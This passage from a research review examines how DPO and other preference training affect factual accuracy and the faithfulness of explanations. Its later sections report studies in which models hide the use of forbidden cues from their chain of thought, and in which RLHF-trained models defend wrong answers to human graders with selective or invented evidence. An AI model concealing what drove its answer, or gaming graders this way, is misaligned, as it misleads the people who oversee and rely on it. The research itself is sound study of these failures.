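The contrast within the pairs probably made the damage worse. SFT on the same retrieval-backed texts scored only about 2 points lower than SFT on text from memory. In the DPO pairs, though, the chosen text was always written with access to documents and the rejected text never was, so every pair rewarded the sort of detail that documents supply. For example, if the chosen explanation of the swelling crisp bag gives a cabin altitude taken from an article and the rejected one gives no figure, the model can reduce its loss by learning to give a figure,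 which it will have to invent when it doesn't have the article. The retrieval-backed biographies didn't contain more claims than the others (34.5 on average against 36.4), yet the trained model made 47.6, so it can't simply have copied a higher number of claims from the chosen texts.

Gu and colleagues found the same failure with Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge questions and a different checker. When only the chosen answers were generated with a reference document in the prompt, the share of sentences without errors fell from 49 to 39 per cent, and the model wrote more than twice as many sentences. The share rose to 59 per cent when a different model, InternLM2, wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, and to 78 per cent with the model's own answers. Text from another source was therefore less helpful than the model's own, but it did no harm when both answers in a pair came from the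 same source.

### Accuracy, length and helpfulness in a larger model

Lin and colleagues then trained Llama 2 70B on general instructions, using pairs ranked by helpfulness and pairs ranked by the share of true claims. Alpaca Fact is a set of user questions that call for facts, such as "How did US states get their names?" The last column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers over those of the model trained with helpfulness pairs.

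| Training | Biographies: true / false | Alpaca Fact: true / false | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 27.1 |
| Then DPO, helpfulness pairs | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 50.0 |
| Then DPO, accuracy pairs | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 40.8 |
| Then DPO, both kinds | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 51.7 |

Training on pairs ranked by accuracy reduced false claims on both tests. The biographies contained 9 per cent fewer claims after training. Cutting that many claims at random would have lowered the number of false ones from 26.8 to about 24.5, and the actual figure was 23.9, so most of the fall came from making fewer claims. On Alpaca Fact, false claims fell by a third while true claims rose slightly, so the improvement there was in accuracy.

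The full FLAME method starts from a different supervised model, trained on its own answers to factual questions and on human answers to the rest. DPO on both kinds of pair then made this model's answers to Alpaca Fact more accurate, but it raised the number of false claims per biography from 19.5 to 28.5 while adding only 6 true ones. The final model was more accurate than one trained the standard way, but less accurate on biographies than it had been before DPO.

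The labels on the accuracy pairs were also noisy. Lin and colleagues ranked responses by the number of errors their checker found and by the number people found. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Mask-DPO: leaving out misleading sentences

An accurate label for a whole response can still be wrong for many of its sentences. Mask-DPO, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, addresses this by labelling sentences one by one:

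1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. ANAH-v2, a checker trained to find hallucinations, marks each sentence true or false.
3. The answer with the highest share of true sentences becomes the chosen text, and the answer with the lowest share becomes the rejected text. Pairs are dropped if the chosen text has no true sentence or the rejected text has no false one.
4. Training ignores the false sentences in the chosen text and the true sentences in the rejected text.

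Let $\Delta(s)$ be the change in a sentence's log-probability since the reference model, given the prompt and the sentences before it. The loss has the same form as in DPO, but the margin includes only some of the sentences:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\ln \sigma(\beta m_{\text{mask}})$$

$$m_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{\text{true } s \text{ in } y_c} \Delta(s) \;-\; \sum_{\text{false } s \text{ in } y_r} \Delta(s)$$

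Here is how the two methods would treat four sentences about the crisp bag:

| Sentence | Found in | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cabin air is thinner than at sea level. (true) | Chosen text | Raises its probability | Raises its probability |
| The bag is full of helium. (false) | Chosen text | Raises its probability | Ignores it |
| The factory sealed the bag near sea level. (true) | Rejected text | Lowers its probability | Ignores it |
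| The cabin air drops to outside pressure. (false) | Rejected text | Lowers its probability | Lowers its probability |

Masking has a side effect. If both texts open with the same true sentence, it cancels out of the ordinary DPO margin. With masking it counts only in the chosen text, so training makes it more probable. Mask-DPO therefore includes some imitation of true sentences, much as SFT does, and this may be part of why it works. (F-DPO, from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), instead corrects pairs whose preference label conflicts with the facts.)

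Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics from the same collection.

| Training | Score from ANAH-v2 (%) | True sentences | False sentences | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 461 | 476 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 68.4 | 447 | 206 | 23.4 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 548 | 161 | 25.6 |

Masking produced about 100 more true sentences and 45 fewer false ones than plain DPO. The size of the overall gain depends on the checker. Mask-DPO cut false sentences by 66 per cent when scored with ANAH-v2, which had also labelled the training pairs. When scored with FActScore, it cut false claims by only 13 per cent and left the number of true claims about the same. Some of this gap may arise because FActScore had difficulty finding evidence for these questions, but the model may also have learned to write sentences that ANAH-v2 rates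 as true, whether or not they are.

On biographies, a task absent from training, Mask-DPO raised FActScore from 30.3 to 39.4, close to the 40.5 of a Llama model almost nine times larger. False claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The biographies contained 43 per cent fewer claims in total, and cutting that many without changing the share that were true would have produced about five sixths of the fall in false claims. Tian and colleagues' method, applied to the same model, scored 38.0, with 15.9 true claims and 24.0 false ones per biography. Gu and colleagues did not report biography results for plain DPO with their own labels, so the biographies don't show how much masking itself contributed.

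The range of training topics also mattered. Training with one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0, while training with three questions on each of 894 topics, the same total number of questions, gave 65.0.

### Preference pairs against online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model writes during training, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of texts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues compared the two using Llama 3.1 8B, which they prompted to reason at length before each answer.

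Their supervised stage is a stronger baseline than most. For each of about 3,000 questions, the model wrote ten responses, and SFT used only the one with the highest precision (the share of claims that the evidence supports). For DPO, they sampled ten responses to each of about 4,000 further questions and took the pair with the widest gap in precision for each question. The gap had to be at least 10 points. The two responses also had to be within about 10 per cent of each other in length, because the more accurate one is usually shorter. This left 3,700 pairs.

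The online method used a reward with three parts. If a response makes $N$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them,

$$R = \frac{S}{N+1} + \lambda \ln(1+S) + \mu J$$

where $J$ is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant. The main version set $\lambda$ to 0 and $\mu$ to 0.1. The results are averages over six tests, with VeriScore counting the claims and GPT-4o judging overall quality.

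| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then online reinforcement learning | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

SFT improved precision partly by making answers less detailed, as the number of supported claims fell by a quarter. DPO then raised precision by another 12 points and brought the number of supported claims above its level before SFT, so shorter answers can't explain this gain. This is among the best evidence that preference pairs add something beyond imitation of accurate text. The comparison is still confounded, because the DPO stage used new questions and nobody continued SFT on the chosen responses in the DPO pairs.

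DPO made the answers less helpful. GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's only 38 per cent of the time, and less than half the time on every one of the six tests. The online model avoided this, but the two methods also had different goals, because only the online reward included a judgement of quality. Without that term, the online model's preference rate was 43.5 per cent, so the term accounts for about two thirds of its lead over DPO. Rewarding precision and detail but not quality raised precision to 74.5 per cent but lowered the preference rate to 36.9 per cent, because the model added true general statements with little bearing on the question. DPO may have taught the same habit, since its pairs did not penalise it.

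A second comparison is less favourable to DPO. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with pairs matched for length in the same way. In long answers, DPO lowered the share of false claims from 76.2 to 66.9 per cent, while online training with VeriScore as the reward lowered it to 51.7. Their own method, which lowered it to 45.8, gives a reward of 1 if nothing in the response contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, so adding true statements around an error does not raise the reward. The model trained this way kept nearly the same number of correct claims. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell by 1.4 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for the model trained on VeriScore.

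### An attempt to reproduce the gains

These results come from the people who designed the methods. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, including FLAME and the online method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They repeated each method in a setting close to the original, then applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and scored them in the same way.

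A replication of FLAME in the original 70-billion-parameter setting reproduced its gain in accuracy on biographies, with a FActScore of 54.2 compared with the published 47.9. It did not reproduce FLAME's helpfulness, as a judge preferred FLAME to the standard model 38 per cent of the time, compared with the published 51 per cent.

In the common test, no method made the original model substantially more accurate. FLAME's biographies had a precision of 33.8 per cent, compared with 35.1 for the original model, and made 15 per cent fewer claims. Counting only false claims would have shown an improvement, but only because the model wrote less. Amatya and colleagues also compared each finished model with the version from its supervised stage. On long answers, the later stage changed precision by less than 3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

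This seriously challenges the published gains but doesn't refute them. The researchers trained each method once, updated only a small set of added weights and used smaller training budgets, with the online method getting a tenth of its published training. They also started from a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, whereas Lin and colleagues started from an untuned one, which may have had more room to improve. The five methods they tested didn't include Mask-DPO or Tian and colleagues' method.

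Their audit of the measurements found that between 36 and 46 per cent of the biographies from methods that gave long answers contained true claims that did not address the prompt. Excluding such claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca Fact. Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. Ranking answers by VeriScore therefore penalises many true statements.

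### Summaries and near-identical pairs

Ye and colleagues used DPO to make one-sentence summaries more consistent with their sources. They made the two summaries in each pair nearly identical. One was the best candidate from beam search, which tracks several likely continuations as it generates text. The other was either the second-best candidate or the text produced by choosing the most probable word at each step. They kept only the pairs on which their two consistency measures agreed, discarding 27 to 37 per cent.

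The table shows results for news articles. AlignScore measures consistency and was not used to label the pairs. A ChatGPT model judged overall quality.

| Model | AlignScore before DPO | AlignScore after DPO | Preferred to the summaries before DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0 |

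Only BART and GPT-J had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries, so only they show DPO improving on SFT for this task. Their gains were large, but some human summaries of these articles contain details that the article doesn't support, so the gains may partly come from DPO correcting a tendency, learned during SFT, to add such details.

The judge usually preferred the earlier summaries and, when asked why, cited their extra detail. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their models left out details to avoid errors, but they did not count claims, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from omission.

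Training worked better when the two summaries in a pair were similar. BART scored about 86 when trained on near-identical pairs and 72 when trained on pairs that set the best candidate against a randomly sampled summary. Razin and colleagues' work suggests that training on similar texts can make the chosen one less probable, so this result is encouraging for pairs that consist of a sound explanation and a copy with one error. Ye and colleagues saw no collapse in any of their models, although they measured the finished summaries and did not track probabilities.

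### Would the gains carry over to explanations?

In some ways an explanation resembles other long answers. It contains several factual claims, the model can write many versions of it, and DPO treats it like any other text. Some prompts in these experiments ask for explanations, such as the Alpaca Fact question about the names of US states, so the one-third fall in false claims on Alpaca Fact is more relevant here than the results on biographies. Training on pairs ranked by accuracy probably reduces false statements in at least some explanations.

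But a biography doesn't have to support a conclusion, so a model that is unsure where someone went to school can leave the school out. An explanation fails without its key premise. Without the claim about thinner cabin air, the crisps explanation would contain only the claims that the factory sealed the bag near sea level and that the gas inside pushes outwards. Both are true, but they don't explain why the bag swells during the flight. Several of the methods improved their scores partly by omitting claims, which would do more damage to explanations.

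Ranking by precision also doesn't teach a model about structure. The sound crisps explanation, the disordered one and the passage about oxygen all have a precision of 1.00. Tian and colleagues and Lin and colleagues discarded pairs with equal scores, so their procedures would not teach a model to prefer the sound explanation to either of the others.

Causal claims could make the ranking favour the worse explanation. Suppose a checker finds no web page stating that the gas in the bag pushes outwards harder than the cabin air pushes in, and marks that claim unsupported. The sound explanation then scores 0.80 and the oxygen passage still scores 1.00, so DPO would train the model to prefer the irrelevant text. This is a realistic danger because VeriScore has a poor record on the claims it rejects. A reward that penalises only contradictions, like the one in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*,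 would avoid this problem, but it would not penalise invented claims that the documents do not mention.

Finally, an explanation can use true statements to support a wrong answer, and a ranking by accuracy might favour it over a mostly sound explanation of the right answer. Even when the answer is right, true statements may not be enough to justify it. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) examined explanations of correct verdicts on possible misinformation, ranking the steps in each by how much they contributed to the verdict. Only about 13 per cent of the explanations contained four or fewer steps that were enough to support the verdict.

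An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take one supervised model and several thousand questions with known answers, spread over as many topics as possible. They would give the model the right answer each time, so that changes in its choice of answer could not affect the result, and have it write ten explanations. Experts would label a large sample of the claims, and of the links between them, to check the automatic labels. The researchers would then train three versions of the model, several times each:

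- SFT on the chosen explanations.
- DPO on the same chosen explanations, with rejected ones that contain a smaller share of true claims.
- DPO with pairs ranked by the share of claims that are both true and necessary, which is how *Eat Your Precision* (2026) defines precision.

The chosen and rejected texts should be similar in length in both DPO versions. The third version would need its own SFT control if its chosen explanations differed from those in the second.

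For each model, experts who don't know how it was trained would count the true, false and necessary claims and the faulty links in its explanations of new questions. They could also check separately for self-contradiction and missing steps, as in the list from *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025). Another model would then try to work out the answer from the question and the explanation, a test used in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). Before this test, the researchers should delete any sentence in the explanation that simply states the answer.

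If the second version made fewer false claims than the first and kept as many necessary ones, the rejected examples would have made explanations more accurate. If it made fewer false claims but also fewer necessary ones, it would have learned to leave out the difficult parts. If only the third version also had fewer faulty links and made the answer easier to work out, the problem would be ranking by precision alone, not training on pairs.

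## When preference training rewards convincing but false or misleading reasons

In most preference data, people or model judges pick the response they prefer rather than ranking responses by accuracy. Online raters overlook more factual errors when the wording is assertive. If a confident false explanation of the swelling crisp bag beats a plain true one often enough, DPO will make the false one more probable. Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect while developing FLAME. Training on pairs ranked by helpfulness increased the number of false claims, while training on pairs ranked by accuracy reduced it.

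### What general preferences do to factuality

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* measured the problem in seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Its data came from the Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs ranked by people and model judges. GPT-4o-mini marked every response as factual or hallucinated. A language model also wrote corrupted copies of correct answers, each with two or three subtle errors. The balanced dataset had 45,000 pairs.

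Some pairs had a hallucinated response as the chosen text and a factual one as the rejected text, so ordinary DPO would reinforce the error. The researchers' method, F-DPO, swaps the two texts in these pairs, a step called label flipping. It also adds a factuality margin, which strengthens training on every pair that contrasts a factual text with a hallucinated one.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10. The table shows the hallucination rate, which the researchers define as the percentage of answers that scored below 5. They tested flipping without the margin on five of the models.

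| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with flipped labels | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | – | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | – | 11.6 |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate of bad answers in five models and lowered it in two. F-DPO produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, and a lower rate than before training in all but Gemma 2 2B, where the rate still rose. All the rates are consistent with a test of 500 answers, which would make some of the differences small. Ordinary DPO would have added four bad answers for Qwen2.5 14B and 28 for Qwen2 7B.

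Ordinary DPO harmed four of the five models in the flipped-labels column. Flipping the labels alone brought three of those four below their starting rates and Llama 3 8B to within 0.2 points of its own. This is good evidence that the wrongly ordered pairs caused most of the harm.

The size of F-DPO's gains is less certain, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the data and judged the results. Its labelling instructions were extremely strict and counted vague, incomplete or unverifiable text as hallucinated, while its judging instructions called for leniency. Its factuality scores also sometimes reflected something other than truth. When a user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the DPO model complied and scored 1 out of 10 for factuality, while the F-DPO model refused and scored 9. On a sample of outputs, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with human scores at 0.8, which supports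 the scores in general but doesn't show that they are unbiased between the two methods.

The gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 user requests from outside the training data. After F-DPO, the hallucination rate fell for four of the seven models and rose for three. Qwen3 8B, which had improved most on the researchers' own test, rose from 1.7 to 3.0 per cent. The harm from ordinary DPO also appeared on AlpacaEval, where the rate rose for six of the seven models, though usually by only a few answers.

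The researchers compared F-DPO with supervised fine-tuning for one model, Qwen2.5 14B, on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The starting model chose the true answer 50.0 per cent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on factually correct examples lowered this to 39.3 per cent, ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2 and F-DPO raised it to 58.5. These figures favour preference pairs with factual labels over imitating correct examples, but they measure which answer a model picks, not how many errors it makes when explaining that answer.

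### What a margin of 100 does to the gradient

F-DPO subtracts a fixed amount from the DPO margin $m$:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

After flipping, $\Delta h$ is 1 if the chosen text is factual and the rejected text is hallucinated, and 0 if both have the same label. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100. Because $\lambda$ is a constant, it changes only the strength of an update, not which texts the update favours. The strength is now proportional to $\sigma(\beta(\lambda\,\Delta h - m))$.

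The table gives this factor for a $\beta$ of 0.1, which *DPO Trainer* lists as the default in TRL, the training library the researchers used.

| Margin $m$ | Equal labels, as in ordinary DPO | Factual text against hallucinated text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

With $\lambda$ at 100, the updates from a pair with a factual and a hallucinated text stay at nearly full strength until the chosen text has become vastly more probable relative to the rejected one, instead of fading as the model learns the pair. At a margin of 50, they are about 150 times as strong as those from a pair with equal labels.

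Some of F-DPO's gain could therefore come from training harder on the most useful pairs, which a developer could also do by repeating them. The researchers did not test that. The setting also removes the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found necessary to stop output from degenerating, and it leaves more room for the chosen text's probability to fall. However, F-DPO's answers did not degenerate, and their helpfulness scores on AlpacaEval stayed close to those of the starting models.

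The formula also casts doubt on another of the paper's tests, which used the margin without flipping. Qwen2 7B's hallucination rate was 15.0 per cent in this test, down from 23.8 per cent under ordinary DPO, which the researchers took as a sign that the margin makes training robust to bad labels. But $\Delta h$ is −1 in a pair that wrongly prefers the hallucinated text. If the researchers applied the formula unchanged, the factor for that pair would start at 0.00005, so the margin would have almost removed such pairs from training.

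### Explanations that hide what the model used

An explanation can mislead even if all its statements are true. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studied models that used information they had been told to ignore and then left it out of their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The paper calls this chain-of-thought hacking.

In their Math Book test, the model solved an algebra problem with a small book of problems and solutions in its prompt. The book included the solution to that problem, but the prompt told the model not to use the solutions. In their BiasQA test, the model chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about, for example, a client and a toolmaker. The prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

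Ferreira and colleagues measured how much the model used the forbidden cue by removing it and asking again. They replaced the relevant solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". A large change in the answers meant the model had been relying on the cue. Another model checked whether the explanations acknowledged the cue.

The first experiment tested selection without training. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each problem, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model chose the one it scored highest. In the Math Book test, this raised accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. The reward model gave higher scores to correct answers and lower scores to responses that admitted breaking the rule against using the solution, so a correct answer scored best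 when its explanation didn't mention it.

Those figures need careful reading. Selection also raised accuracy when the solution was absent, from 56.4 to 78.6 per cent, so the benefit of having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The fall in acknowledgement amounts to two or three responses out of 254. The test does show that the reward model did nothing to expose the model's existing reliance on the solution. In BiasQA, by contrast, reliance on the cue clearly grew. The profession's effect on the share of stereotyped answers rose from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgement rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent.

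Ferreira and colleagues then used DPO. The model wrote ten responses to each training question, and the responses with the highest and lowest reward became the chosen and rejected texts. The clearest result came from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B in the Math Book test, where the researchers sampled 16 responses per problem and scored the majority answer. With the 8-billion-parameter reward model, DPO raised accuracy from 51.3 to 88.8 per cent when the solution was present and from 33.5 to 49.6 per cent when it was absent. The benefit of having the solution more than doubled, from 17.8 to 39.2 percentage points, but the measured rate of acknowledgement was zero before and after training.

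A fact-checker would not catch an explanation whose only fault is that it is unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. Every line of the algebra may be correct, and the explanation may be clear and relevant.

### Telling the reward model what the model used

The proposed fix gives the reward model the result of the removal test. If the answer changes when the cue is removed, the researchers append a sentence to the response, written as if by the model, stating that it used the cue. The reward model then usually gives the response a lower score, even if the explanation itself doesn't mention the cue. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the wording alone doesn't explain the results.

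One version of the repair adds the admission whenever the model's answers with and without the cue differ. A stricter version adds it only when the answer is correct or stereotyped with the cue but not without it. The first version needs no answer key but is noisier, because a model can also change its answer by chance.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer the cue suggested without acknowledging the cue, but gave a different answer when the cue was absent. The repaired columns use the stricter version.

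| Explanations that hid the cue (%) | Before | DPO, 8B reward model | Repaired | DPO, 27B reward model | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, single response | 24.8 | 25.7 | 22.8 | 27.2 | 23.6 |
| Math Book, majority of 16 | 27.2 | 34.0 | 31.6 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
| BiasQA, single response | 13.7 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 20.8 | 12.3 |
| BiasQA, majority of 16 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 11.7 |

DPO raised the share in six of the eight comparisons. Both exceptions used BiasQA and the smaller reward model, so the effect depends on which reward model labels the pairs. With the two versions of the repair, the share was lower than after ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 comparisons. The improvement in the Math Book test was small, and for the majority answers the repaired models still hid the cue more often than the untrained model.

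The BiasQA improvement is larger but partly misleading. With the 27-billion-parameter reward model and the majority answer, the stricter repair lowered the share of stereotyped answers from 69.4 to 64.2 per cent when the profession was visible, but raised it from 48.5 to 54.2 per cent when the profession was hidden. About half of the reduction in the gap between the two conditions therefore came from more stereotyped answers when the profession was hidden, which does not make the model more honest or less biased.

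The method also requires knowing which cue to remove. This is easy when researchers plant a solution in the prompt, but harder for an ordinary explanation, where the possible influences include the user's tone, the order of the options and anything the model learned in training.

### When graders cannot check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as proof that human feedback teaches models to mislead people. The study used reinforcement learning with a reward model, not DPO. Its model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. People with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

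Training raised the share of answers that people accepted by 6.0 percentage points with one reward model and 9.4 with another, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with one trained on general chatbot preferences. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments containing subtle causal fallacies.

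Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the original experiment's code. It cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, so the model usually could not know the answer. The reward models saw the question and the argument but not the passage, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with a newer language model, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose along with the reward.

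The replication covered only one of the three original experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. The original researchers defend the missing passage as a realistic model of judges who have no time to check long texts. Even so, the original results no longer support the claim that ordinary training with human feedback has this effect by default. They show what can happen when the writer lacks the facts and the grader can't check them. A developer could recreate those conditions by having a model explain news stories without seeing the evidence and a judge rank the explanations without seeing it either.

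### Labels that come from interventions

Researchers can test an explanation by changing something and seeing whether the explanation predicted the result, instead of asking which explanation looks better. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for explanations of reward models. Its explainer takes two responses to a prompt and names features that might have made the reward model prefer one of them, such as an ordered list of steps.

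A language model then tests each proposed feature by adding it to the response with the lower reward, which should raise that response's score, and removing it from the one with the higher reward, which should lower that response's score. Features that pass both tests go into the chosen text, and an equal number that fail at least one go into the rejected text. A plausible explanation that doesn't match the reward model's behaviour therefore becomes a rejected example.

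The researchers first fine-tuned the explainer on feature lists written by GPT-4o, then applied DPO. They tested three explainers on each of three reward models, using 300 new pairs of responses and a different model to edit them. The table shows the percentage of proposed features that passed both tests.

| Explainer | First reward model: SFT | First: then DPO | Second: SFT | Second: then DPO | Third: SFT | Third: then DPO |
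|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32.3 | 48.4 | 27.1 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.8 | 44.4 | 25.5 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 33.0 | 45.4 | 27.7 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 45.3 |

DPO improved all nine combinations, by 5 to 16 points. This is encouraging evidence that preference pairs can make explanations of a model's behaviour more accurate, and it is consistent with the gains Admoni and colleagues found using pairs based on the influence of input words. But more than half of the proposed features still failed at least one test. The supervised baseline was trained on GPT-4o's untested lists rather than the verified ones, so better chosen texts could account for much of the gain. The explainer also describes a separate reward model, and such explanations are easier to test than a model's reasons for its own answer.

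The explanations revealed reward-model biases that matter for labelling preference data. One reward model seemed to favour padding, polished vocabulary and more definite wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect". He et al. added these features to rejected responses and retrained the reward model to resist them. Its score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. Training on the same amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2, so the targeted examples contributed only about 2.5 points of the gain.

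### Are the labels at fault, or DPO?

A defender of DPO can argue that all these failures come from the labels, since DPO learns whatever preferences they encode, and much of the evidence supports this. In the F-DPO experiments, flipping the wrongly ordered pairs removed most of the harm. Ferreira and colleagues found that selecting responses with a reward model increased reliance on stereotypes before any DPO training.

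The training loss affects how much harm a bad label does. When the chosen explanation is false and the rejected one is true, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen text teaches the falsehood, while DPO also trains the model away from the true explanation. Correct labels don't remove every problem, because each one applies to a whole text. Gu and colleagues masked individual sentences for this reason.

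Changing the loss is easy to get wrong, however. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) score each response for factual support, reasoning structure and certainty, then add the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores to the DPO margin. They report better results than DPO in mathematics, question answering, summarisation and dialogue. As printed, however, their formula weakens the update when the chosen response has the better score and strengthens it when the rejected response does. At the start of training, a score difference of 1 in favour of the chosen response scales the update by 0.27, while the same difference against it scales the update by 0.73. This is the reverse of F-DPO's margin, and it gives the largest updates to the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. The gains may instead come from the method's lower weighting of pairs with uncertain scores.

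Better labels have a more basic limit when the goal is faithfulness to the model. A faithful explanation and an unfaithful one can have the same words, and such a pair cancels out of the DPO margin and teaches nothing, however well it is labelled. Ferreira and colleagues' repair avoids the problem by penalising answers that depended on the cue. That can teach a model to stop using the cue, but it doesn't reward a model for admitting that it used the cue, because the reward model's input contains an admission whether or not the model made one.
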